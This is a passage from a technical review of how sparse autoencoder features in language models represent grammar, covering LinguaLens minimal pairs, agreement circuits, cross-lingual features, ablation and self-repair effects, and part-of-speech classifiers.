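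The selected features usually met the first condition but rarely the second. For agreement in GPT-2, ablation raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but it also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical ones by 0.23. Across 13 kinds of grammatical rule and six models, the features met all three conditions with statistical significance for only one kind of rule in one model. Hardy and Padó suggest that many of the selected features carry information about general fluency. They also raise the possibility that the SAEs failed to separate the error signal from other features.

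A search for grammatical features needs a different contrast, in which both sentences are acceptable but only one contains the construction.

### Turning a construction on and off

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, built pairs of this second kind for 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from plural nouns and the passive to metaphor and politeness. For each phenomenon, they wrote five pairs by hand, had a language model expand these to 50, then edited and reviewed the results. One pair for "be" as a linking verb matches "My grandmother was a nurse" with "My grandmother worked as a nurse". They ran the pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE at each of its 32 layers.

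The second sentence in a minimal pair should differ from the first as little as possible, keep its meaning and stay grammatical, but these aims can conflict. One published pair contrasts "He was able to stabilize the situation" with "He was able to stable the situation", which is ungrammatical. Jing and colleagues suggest replacing "is eaten" with "eats" as an example of a minimal edit for the passive. On its own, that edit turns "the fish is eaten" into "the fish eats", which changes the meaning because the fish is now eating instead of being eaten.

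To score a feature $k$, they count it as on in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold, set at its median over the corpus. Let $Z_k^{(1)}$ be 1 if the feature is on in the sentence with the construction and 0 if it is off, and let $Z_k^{(0)}$ be the same for the sentence without it. The probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are

$$\text{PS}_k = P\big(Z_k^{(1)} = 1 \mid Z_k^{(0)} = 0\big) \qquad \text{PN}_k = P\big(Z_k^{(0)} = 0 \mid Z_k^{(1)} = 1\big)$$

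Sufficiency is the chance that adding the construction switches the feature on, given that it was off. Necessity is the chance that removing the construction switches the feature off, given that it was on. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{FRC}_k = \frac{2\,\text{PS}_k\,\text{PN}_k}{\text{PS}_k + \text{PN}_k}$$

In an invented example, a feature gives these results on 50 pairs for the passive.

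| | Off in the active sentence | On in the active sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **On in the passive sentence** | 36 pairs | 4 pairs |
| **Off in the passive sentence** | 8 pairs | 2 pairs |

The feature is off in 36 + 8 = 44 of the active sentences, and the passive switches it on in 36 of those, so its sufficiency is PS = 36/44 = 0.82. It is on in 36 + 4 = 40 of the passive sentences and off in the active partners of 36 of those, so its necessity is PN = 36/40 = 0.90. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90) = 0.86. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a feature with a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.1 would score 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

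For each phenomenon and layer, Jing and colleagues kept the quarter of features whose activation changed most between the paired sentences and ranked them by combined score. They then used GPT-4o to examine the activations of the top ten and select the features that seemed to match the phenomenon. Three linguists reviewed 290 such decisions and agreed with 279. The published scores are averages over the selected features, at most three per phenomenon in each layer.

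| Level | PS, English | PN, English | Combined, English | Combined, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology (word forms) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics (language in use) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Syntax ranks first in both languages, but the English scores are close together and the linguistic levels overlap. For example, Jing and colleagues list the passive under both syntax and semantics, the imperative under syntax and pragmatics, and the English past tense under morphology and semantics.

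A high score also doesn't show that a feature is syntactic in the strict sense. A feature for forms of the word "be" would score very well at distinguishing "My grandmother was a nurse" from "My grandmother worked as a nurse". Researchers would need a third sentence, such as "My grandmother was sleeping", to tell whether the feature responds to the word or the construction. Jing and colleagues ran extra controls like this for three features. Their past-tense feature fired in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of those with the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". The feature for intransitive verbs, which take no object, is more persuasive because no particular word or ending marks such verbs. It fired in 74 of 80 intransitive sentences and in none of the control sentences, which used verbs with one object, verbs with two objects, linking verbs and modal verbs.

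### Scoring features on the pairs that selected them

Choosing the best features and scoring them on the same 50 pairs tends to inflate the scores, because features that did well partly by luck are more likely to be chosen. The effect could be considerable here because the search covers so many features. Feature numbers in the LinguaLens paper run as high as 248,593, which suggests that each layer's dictionary has about 250,000 entries.

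A rough calculation gives an upper estimate of how many features could score well by chance. Suppose that none of the 250,000 features has anything to do with the passive, and each is on in half of the sentences at random. A typical feature would score 0.5, but about seven would reach 0.8 or more, close to the published English average for syntax. In practice, an unrelated feature will usually do the same thing in both sentences of a pair, because they share most of their words. If unrelated features changed between the two sentences in only a fifth of pairs, a typical one would score 0.2 and about a dozen would reach 0.5. Chance therefore probably raises the LinguaLens scores but doesn't fully explain them. GPT-4o's check should also remove some of the features that scored well by chance, but it relied on the same sentences.

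The remedy is to select features on some pairs and score them on others. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this for the 67 BLiMP sets in seven models. They studied units, the individual numbers in the residual stream, rather than SAE features. For each set, they found the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one half of the pairs, then repeated the search in the other half. The two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap dropped to about 1%.

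They also ablated the units selected on one half and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. So the selection carried over reliably to new sentences, but the effect of ablating the selected units varied widely between models, from a drop of 0.76% in one to 20.91% in another.

Jing and colleagues report no scores on held-out pairs. Holding out half of the data for scoring would leave only 25 pairs per phenomenon for the search through 250,000 features.

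### Strengthening and removing the selected features

The interventions in LinguaLens provide a partly independent check because they use newly generated text. For each of five phenomena, Jing and colleagues took the three features with the highest combined scores. They either ablated a feature or set its activation to 10 to enhance the phenomenon. GPT-4o then compared the result with the unmodified output and judged whether the phenomenon was more or less prominent. They used random features from the same layer as the control.

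| Phenomenon (layer) | Enhancement succeeded | Random features | Ablation succeeded | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense (8) | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verb (18) | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Causality (22) | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Simile (26) | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Politeness (31) | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

Enhancing similes succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 52% for the control, which enhanced random features. With 50 trials per condition, only three of the ten gaps between target and control are clearly larger than chance would produce: enhancing linking verbs, enhancing politeness and ablating politeness. The gap for enhancing similes is borderline. These results don't fully support Jing and colleagues' conclusion that all their features show clear causal effects, especially for ablation.

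Enhancing a feature can also produce the intended change while making the text incoherent. With the past-tense feature enhanced, the model used past-tense verbs more often. But when asked to tell a story about itself, it wrote "I was asked for the story" and then broke into fragments such as "I having me had".

Jing and colleagues suggest that ablation has a weak effect because several features support the same phenomenon and compensate for one another. They tested part of this idea on similes and politeness, each of which had four related features in layer 26. Ablating more of the four raised the success rate, but ablating more random features also raised the control rate, so the advantage over random features hardly grew. If other features compensate, many must lie outside these four, perhaps in other layers.

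### Why finding the best features gives no share

LinguaLens can't measure what share of a dictionary's features are syntactic, because it starts from a phenomenon and looks for the features that fit it best. Suppose there are two dictionaries of 250,000 features, one with 2,000 syntactic features (0.8%) and the other with 150,000 (60%). If each contains a few excellent features for the passive, the relative clause and so on, both get the same scores.

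With ten candidates for each of 145 phenomena, GPT-4o examined at most 1,450 features in a layer, or only about 0.6% of a dictionary of that size. The number of syntactic features found also depends on how many syntactic phenomena the researchers listed.

Jing and colleagues' map of the layers has the same limit, because it covers only previously selected features and leaves out everything else that fired. They ran 50 English sentences through the model and recorded which of the selected features were most active. Plurals, past tense and the passive were prominent in layers 0 to 2, and metaphor and personification in layers 17 to 31. Their four stages aren't cleanly divided either, since coordination appears in both the second and third, and the imperative appears in the last, which they associate with deep semantics and rhetoric.

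Another approach is to start with the features that fire on a text and check whether they follow its topic or its form. The exploratory LessWrong post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* does this with GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. The author collected 241 sets of matched texts, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For each combination of topic and form, the author picked the five "specialist" features that fired most selectively on it, then compared these lists across 19 pairs of forms that shared a topic.

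The lists had little in common. The overlap score was the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists, so two lists of five that shared one feature would score 1/9, or 0.11. The average score was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs shared no features. The author concluded that specialist features detect syntax. But "syntax" here includes mathematical notation, formality, emoji and the difference between Spanish and German. Texts that differ in these ways contain different tokens, so token features would explain the result at least as well as grammatical features. The author also didn't compare these scores with the overlap between unrelated topics.

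When the author compared the activations of all features instead of only the specialists, the texts grouped by topic. In GPT-2 Small, the average similarity was 0.50 for texts on the same topic and 0.14 for texts on different topics. In Gemma, the averages were 0.83 and 0.70. So the same dictionary can look organised by form or by topic, depending on which features one selects.

### A census of the dictionary

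Estimating the share of features that are syntactic requires a random sample. A researcher could draw 400 features from all those that ever fire in one layer, and test each on sentences that combine every construction with every set of words. The table shows the activations of three invented features in the simplest version of this test.

| Sentence | Passive feature | Pet feature | Feature for pets in the passive |
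|---|---|---|---|
| The dog was fed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The treaty was signed | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone fed the dog | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Someone signed the treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the construction is the average activation for the two passive sentences minus the average for the two active ones. For the passive feature this is 1.9 − 0.05 = 1.85, while changing the vocabulary changes the activation by only 0.15. For the pet feature, the effect is 0.05 for construction and 1.95 for vocabulary. For the last feature, both effects are 1.0 because it activates only when the construction and the topic occur together, so testing either property alone would misclassify it.

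A real census would need many constructions and vocabularies, and sentences such as "The dog was asleep" to rule out features for the word "was". *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a convenient way to vary the words, which is to shuffle content words only among those with the same detailed grammatical tag, such as plural noun or past-tense verb, and leave words like "the" and "by" in place. The shuffled sentences may still mean something, though. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) found that many sentences in supposedly nonsensical collections make perfect sense. Using several clearly different topics and some rare words would be safer than relying on nonsense alone.

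It would be better to start with passages that activate the sampled feature, including weakly, and edit those, because a fixed list of constructions would miss grammatical features for anything not on the list. Researchers could use half the passages to guess what the feature responds to and the other half to test the guess. They would have to set the rule for counting a feature as syntactic in advance, for example that it keeps at least 80% of its activation when the vocabulary changes and loses at least 80% when the construction changes.

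Suppose that 100 of the 400 features pass, so the estimate is 25%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{400}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 percentage points, which puts the share between roughly 21% and 29%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 features. This is the share of entries. To estimate the share of firings, the researcher would draw random firings from ordinary text and test the features responsible, so that a feature active on many tokens has more chances of selection.

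The margin of error covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the test. If 5% of a dictionary's features are syntactic, and the test detects 90% of those but wrongly passes 5% of the others, the expected result is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%. That is nearly double the true share, and a larger sample would not correct it. The researcher would also need to check some of the classifications by hand, with new sentences, to estimate both kinds of error and adjust the count.

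## Features that mark grammar and features the model acts on

A count of syntactic features would classify each feature by what makes it fire. But a feature can fire on every plural noun in a text without affecting the verbs, in which case it only marks grammar. The model acts on a grammatical feature if removing that feature changes the grammar of what the model writes. Subject-verb agreement shows the difference well because researchers have traced it feature by feature from the noun to the verb.

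### From a plural noun to a plural verb

After "The keys to the cabinet", the model chooses its verb at "cabinet", but the word that settles the choice is three tokens back. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe how a model could connect the two. For this example, the steps would be:

1. The vector that the model looks up for "keys" already contains a component for plural nouns, because "keys" is plural in almost any context. (A word like "deer" has to get its number from its neighbours, as in "one deer".)
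2. In a later layer, part of the attention block, called an attention head, compares "cabinet" with the earlier tokens and gives a high weight to "keys", the subject.
3. The head copies information from "keys" to "cabinet", where the plural component becomes a different one that means roughly "produce a plural verb".
4. This new component lines up with the vectors that the model uses to score "are", "have" and "do", so their scores rise.

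An attention head copies only some of the information at a token, so at the third step it may not copy a feature that fires on "keys". That feature then marks the noun as plural without affecting the verb.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method for finding the features in such a chain. It starts from two prompts that differ in one property, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that records the model's choice, here $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, but gives one feature the activation it has on the second. The resulting change in $m$ is the feature's indirect effect:

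$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

If, to invent some numbers, $m$ is −2.0 for "The teacher" and −0.5 after the edit, the indirect effect is 1.5. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from the slope of $m$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

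In practice they took the slope at ten points between the two activations, because a single slope underestimates effects in the earliest layers.

They applied the method to Pythia-70M, with separate SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. A circuit consists of the features with large estimated effects, together with any important error terms, which are the parts of the activations that the SAEs fail to rebuild. To check how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

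$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's agreement on new sentences, where a node is one feature or error term at one token position. Removing a few of these nodes eliminated the agreement. When they used individual neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. The advantage of features over neurons has since shrunk. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites later work in which circuits made from feed-forward activations were as sparse as those made from SAE features. The SAE circuits also depended heavily on the error terms in the residual stream, so some of the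 information behind agreement does not appear in any feature.

Marks and colleagues examined one circuit by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". To keep the circuit readable, they raised the threshold for including nodes, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuit has two routes. In one, features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. The other also uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with this one. So at least some features in Pythia-70M that seem only to recognise the start of a relative clause also help the model choose verbs.

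In the same study, annotators often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A count of syntactic features based on their labels would probably be too low.

### Counting the features that change the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov object to measuring agreement with a single pair of verbs. A feature could change the balance between "is" and "are" because of their role in forms like "is running", and have no effect on other verbs. Their own measure uses 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. They left out words such as "houses", which are more often nouns. With $v_s$ and $v_p$ for the singular and plural forms of a verb, the core of the measure is

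$$\sum_{v} \frac{-1}{\ln\big(P(v_s) + P(v_p)\big)}\;\ln\frac{P(v_s)}{P(v_p)}$$

The logarithm on the right is positive when the model gives the singular form a higher probability than the plural. The fraction in front gives less weight to improbable verbs, because the ratios between their forms are noisy. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. The log ratio is 0.34 and the weight is 0.11, so this mistake adds only 0.04. If "is" had a probability of 0.01 and "are" 0.04 (invented figures), that pair would contribute −1.39 × 0.33 = −0.46. Two further penalties reduce the score of an edit that changes the combined probability of a verb's two forms, or of all the verbs together.

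To test a feature, they ran the model on a plural sentence but gave the feature its activation from the singular version. The strength of the feature is the share of the gap between the two versions that this edit closes:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{plural, edited}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

where $B$ is the verb measure. They also ran the test in the other direction, and counted a feature as important if its strength exceeded 0.2 either way. The table gives the number of important features in the SAE for each model's lookup vectors, the starting point of the chain.

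| Model | Across a relative clause | Across a prepositional phrase | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For the two larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every feature in the dictionary, because a gradient-based search that needed less compute had missed important ones. Across the three sentence types, they found three distinct features out of 16,384 in Gemma and four out of 32,768 in Llama, less than 0.02% of each dictionary. Unlike a search for the best features, this gives a complete count, but only of features with stronger effects on one grammatical behaviour at one point in each model.

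They also report that Pythia-70M has more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb. They give no total for the markers, so the proportion that affects the verb is unknown. The features that affect the verb are also hard to count. Pythia's eight features for sentences with a relative clause have strengths from 0.20 to 0.64. These add up to 3.6, more than three times what would close the gap, so their effects must overlap. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that many of the directions are far from perpendicular, so changing one feature also changes others, and they suspect that their SAEs split some single features into several.

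All but one of the important features, the exception being in Llama, fired more on plural nouns than on singular ones. In Pythia-70M, the plural features worked mainly by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default. This helps explain why removing plurality usually had more effect than adding it. The strongest feature for sentences with a relative clause closed 64% of the gap when a plural noun was made to look singular, but only 21% when a singular noun was made to look plural. Llama's main plural feature showed the opposite pattern, closing 46% of the gap when plurality was removed and 69% when it was added.

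### Features that can change the verb but normally don't

One feature in Pythia-70M's fifth layer can influence long-distance agreement, but the model does not use it for that. When researchers set the feature to a high value at the end of prompts like "The dogs that the woman sees", the model consistently favoured plural verbs. The feature's ordinary activations, however, followed the number of the nearer noun, "woman", instead of the subject, "dogs". Steering alone would have given the wrong answer, so evidence that the model uses a feature has to include the feature's normal behaviour on the sentences in question.

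The model also uses another feature in the same layer, which sometimes causes errors. When the main subject is plural, this feature fires across the whole clause that follows, apparently so that the information is available wherever the main verb appears. In "The boys that the mother", however, the next verb should agree with "mother", and the feature pushes the model towards a plural. Removing it strengthened the preference for the correct singular, which is as good evidence that the model uses the feature as damage to its grammar would have been.

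### Number, gender and tense across languages

Pythia-70M's main feature for producing plural verbs also promotes Portuguese "são" and French "sont", both of which can mean "they are". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) systematically studied features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, trained on text that is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained a probe on middle-layer activations for each combination of language and grammatical property, such as past tense in French. They then used the slope method of Marks and colleagues to estimate how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output, and kept the top 32 features per probe.

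For a given property, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The features for different properties overlapped much less, by 13.9% on average, although those for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%. That makes sense for languages like French, where one word such as "il" expresses both.

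When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature in the top set for at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so a small number of features carried most of the information the probes used. But these results concern the probes, and the researchers had selected the features for their influence on those same probes. Llama itself might produce plurals and past tenses in some other way.

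In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B, for the truth of a statement rather than grammar. They compared the 200 features most closely aligned with a truth probe with the 200 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two lists shared only 22 features. Ablating 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, while ablating 16 from the probe list alone changed 6%.

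The translation experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues does test the model's output, but by steering rather than ablation. They picked one feature per property by hand and held it at a multiple of its maximum activation while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed that property in the translation, for example from present to past tense, and seldom changed the others. For some properties, however, one feature often wasn't enough. They also had to tune the strength for each language and property, and some translations became incoherent.

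So a single feature can control a grammatical property in several languages. As with the unused feature in Pythia-70M, this doesn't show that the model relies on the feature at its normal strength. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features strongly affected the probes but had no similar effect on the text the model wrote.

### A search for features that detect errors

A model could also maintain its grammar by detecting violations. Hardy and Padó based their search for error detectors on Hu and colleagues' formula, which separates a sentence's message from its grammaticality, $g$. They looked for the part of the model that corresponds to $g$.

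The selected features almost never met all three conditions for an error detector, and none worked for all 13 kinds of rule. Ablating only the top candidate usually affected grammatical sentences as well, so the problem wasn't just that too many features were ablated together (15 at a time in GPT-2).

The count of failures makes the result look slightly more negative than it is. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these dogs", ablation in GPT-2 raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.05. Hardy and Padó intended their third condition to test whether the effect on ungrammatical sentences was larger, and here it clearly was. But their formula compares the two log-likelihoods after ablation instead of the two changes, and that of grammatical sentences was still 0.52 higher, so this case failed. It also failed the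 second condition, because even the small change in grammatical sentences differed significantly from the effect of ablating random features. Subject-verb agreement is a clearer failure, because ablation raised the likelihood of both kinds of sentence almost equally.

We might also expect few error detectors in models that process text from left to right. Such a model assigns a probability to "annoys" in "The cats annoys Tim" before it processes the word. If the features for plural verbs have made that probability low, the error has already caused most of the drop in the sentence's probability by the time a detector could activate. A detector could only affect predictions of the words after the mistake. It might still improve those predictions, since a text with one error is likely to contain others, but the model can assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences without one.

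### When other features make up for the loss

Ablating a feature may have no effect even if the model uses it, because other parts of the model can make up for the loss. The LinguaLens researchers suggested this as an explanation for their own weak results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating a whole attention layer led another layer to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but noisy and incomplete compensation for individual attention heads in several models.

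Suppose that features A and B both favour plural verbs, and either is enough to keep "are" ahead of "is". Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so testing one feature at a time would miss both. Ablating both removes the preference for "are". But if the tested group also includes feature C, which fires on plural nouns but has no effect, ablating all three gives the same result. Group ablation can therefore show that a group contains features the model acts on, but not which ones they are. Testing every subset would identify them, but 20 candidates have about a million subsets.

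Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is often less of a response than it seems. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. They varied the signal in those neurons gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to that of the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the correct answer. The results fitted a straight line:

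$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the main signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. One Gemma neuron's contribution went from −2.1 in the normal model to +3.9 when the signal was fully reversed. The neuron reacted to the main signal in the same way throughout, but someone who compared only the normal and ablated models would think that a backup had switched on.

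If grammatical features behave like this, the result of an ablation depends on how far it moves the signal. Setting a feature to zero and setting it to its average move the signal by different amounts, so studies that use different methods wouldn't be directly comparable. Ahmad and colleagues worked with neurons and other components taken from the model's weights, so it is an open question whether SAE features for grammar behave the same way.

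Group ablation also needs a good control, since removing enough features of any kind will damage a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) includes one, though not for grammar. On one task that a model had to learn from examples in its prompt, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied one attention head in Pythia-70M by ablating 1,024 features one at a time. In 11.0% of cases, the ablation more than halved the influence of a plural-noun feature on a plural-verb feature. Ablating random directions did the same in 11.6% of cases. Without that comparison, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence of a large set of agreement features.

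Even with good controls, a larger group of features does not always have a larger effect. In the True/False experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating more of the shared features changed more answers up to about 96 features. Beyond that, the effect declined because the additional features had the opposite effect on the answers. A group that mixes features for singular and plural verbs could similarly have little net effect, even though the model uses every feature in it.

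Finally, more than one group may pass every test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement from five models, using different sets of sentences. On average, the circuits kept 89.5 to 93.8% of a model's accuracy, and removing them largely eliminated the behaviour. Yet circuits from the same model often differed in structure, even when the sentences were of the same type. One circuit therefore doesn't include all the components a model uses for agreement.

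This complicates the share of effect, because the earlier formula ablates features one at a time and adds up the results. Features A and B would each add nothing to the total, even though together they are the whole mechanism. It would be better to ablate all the syntactic features at once and compare the damage with that from ablating an equally active group of other features. The two effects might still not add up to 100%, because a prediction can depend on both groups. For example, choosing "bark" after "The dogs" requires both a plural verb and knowledge of what dogs do.

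## How many features it takes to tell parts of speech apart

Subject-verb agreement involves only a few words in a sentence, but every word has a part of speech. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) counts the features that a classifier needs to tell the parts of speech apart in Llama-3-8B. The study used a treebank, a body of text in which linguists have marked the grammar of every sentence. Its 252,284 English words and punctuation marks come from news, blogs, legal writing and other sources, and each has one of 17 part-of-speech tags.

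They ran the sentences through the model and recorded the activations of an SAE at layer 30, close to the output. When the model split a word into several tokens, they used only the first. The SAE has 131,072 features, and 130,246 of them fired at least once on the treebank.

### Seventeen classifiers and a coverage rule

For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate words with that tag from all other words. The noun classifier gives each feature a weight $\beta_i$ and computes

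$$\ln\frac{P(\text{noun})}{1 - P(\text{noun})} = b + \sum_i \beta_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation on the word. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |\beta_i|$, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

The classifiers still kept 3,697 features each on average. To find the most important ones for each tag, the researchers ranked the features with positive weights from largest to smallest, then added them in order until 95% of the words with that tag had at least one of the chosen features firing on them. Suppose the top determiner feature fires on 80% of determiners (words like "the" and "this"), the second on a further 10%, and the third on another 6%. Three features then cover 96%, so the determiner group has three members.

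The table gives the real sizes for ten of the tags. Most of these sizes are the paper's percentages multiplied by its feature counts.

| Tag | Share of training text | Features with non-zero weight | Features for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 16.5% | 10,043 | 34 |
| Punctuation | 13.8% | 2,129 | 7 |
| Verb | 10.5% | 7,404 | 52 |
| Adposition ("of", "in") | 9.4% | 6,511 | 16 |
| Determiner | 8.1% | 2,647 | 11 |
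| Adjective | 6.5% | 8,877 | 81 |
| Coordinating conjunction ("and", "or") | 3.3% | 645 | 4 |
| Interjection | 1.0% | 1,010 | 38 |
| X (words that fit no other tag) | 0.2% | 916 | 82 |
| Symbol | 0.2% | 460 | 26 |

The 17 groups add up to 568 features, but some features belong to more than one group, so only 498 are different. About a quarter of the 568 are in the groups for interjections, symbols and X, tags that together make up only 1.4% of the text. X needs more features than any other tag, probably because it's a leftover category whose members have little in common.

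### From 498 features to a share

Only 0.38% of active features (498 of 130,246) are needed to tell the tags apart fairly well. This isn't the share of features that follow grammar. If two features carry the same information about nouns, the penalty tends to make the classifier use one and drop the other, and the coverage rule then excludes most of those that remain. The tags also leave out a lot of grammar, including relative clauses and the passive.

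On the other hand, a feature can help identify nouns without being syntactic. One that fires only on "dog" is strong evidence that a word is a noun. The noun classifier's 10,043 features, nearly 8% of the dictionary, probably include many like this. So the true share of syntactic features could be higher or lower than 0.38%.

The number also depends on the 95% rule. When Bondielli and colleagues varied the threshold, the smallest set had about a third as many features as the largest and scored only about 5 points lower. The choice of layer affected the total less, with 530 features selected at layer 2 and 501 at layer 15. Individual groups changed a good deal, though. Adpositions fell from 71 features at layer 2 to 16 at layer 30, while nouns rose from 12 to 34.

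### Scores and controls

The researchers then trained a classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only the 498 features. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, it tagged 87% of words correctly and had a macro F1 of 0.76. F1 combines precision (the fraction of words given a tag that really have it) with recall (the fraction of words with a tag that the classifier finds). Macro F1 averages this over the tags, so the symbol tag counts as much as the noun tag.

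A second evaluation gave slightly better results, with an accuracy of 0.89 and a macro F1 of 0.81. However, its detailed scores cover 177,410 words, about 70% of the treebank, which looks like the training set rather than a separate test set, so the cross-validation figures are safer to rely on. The weakest detailed scores are for interjections (0.52), symbols (0.49) and X (0.24), while the other 14 tags average 0.89.

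| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Raw lookup vectors, before any layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE features | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE features, with a random tag for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| The 498 features, half replaced at random | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| The 498 features, all replaced at random | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The macro F1 of the SAE features is 0.97 in the paper's text but 0.78 in its table. The 0.97 is almost certainly 0.79 with the digits swapped, so the table is right to within a point. The gap between real and random tags is given in the text as 34 to 37 points. The 34 is the gap in accuracy, so the gap in macro F1 should be 37, and adding that to the random-tag score of 0.42 gives 0.79.

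In the random-tag control, every word type gets an arbitrary tag, so the classifier can succeed only by memorising words. The real tags are much easier to learn, which suggests that the features group words with similar grammar. Bondielli and colleagues also conclude that word identity plays a minor role, but the lookup vectors cast doubt on this because they contain no context and still score just as well as the SAE features. Most English words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so a classifier can do well without using context. A harder test would score only words like "drink", which can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

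Random replacement shows that the 498 features are much more useful than an arbitrary set. But a typical feature in a dictionary this size fires on very few words, so part of the damage may come from replacing active features with ones that rarely fire. Replacements that fire as often as the originals would be a fairer control.

### Groups that fire on the wrong words

The coverage rule ensures that a group fires on words with its tag, but doesn't prevent it from firing on other words. To measure the overlap on held-out text, let $M_{c,c'}$ be the fraction of words with tag $c$ on which at least one feature in the group for tag $c'$ fires. The distinctiveness of tag $c$ is

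$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

which equals 1 if only the right group ever fires on these words, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if all the groups fire equally often. The average was 0.27, well above chance but a long way from 1. The right group fires on about 95% of words, so the sum at the bottom is about 0.95 / 0.27 = 3.5. A typical word therefore activates the right group and two or three wrong ones. An interjection activates about ten groups.

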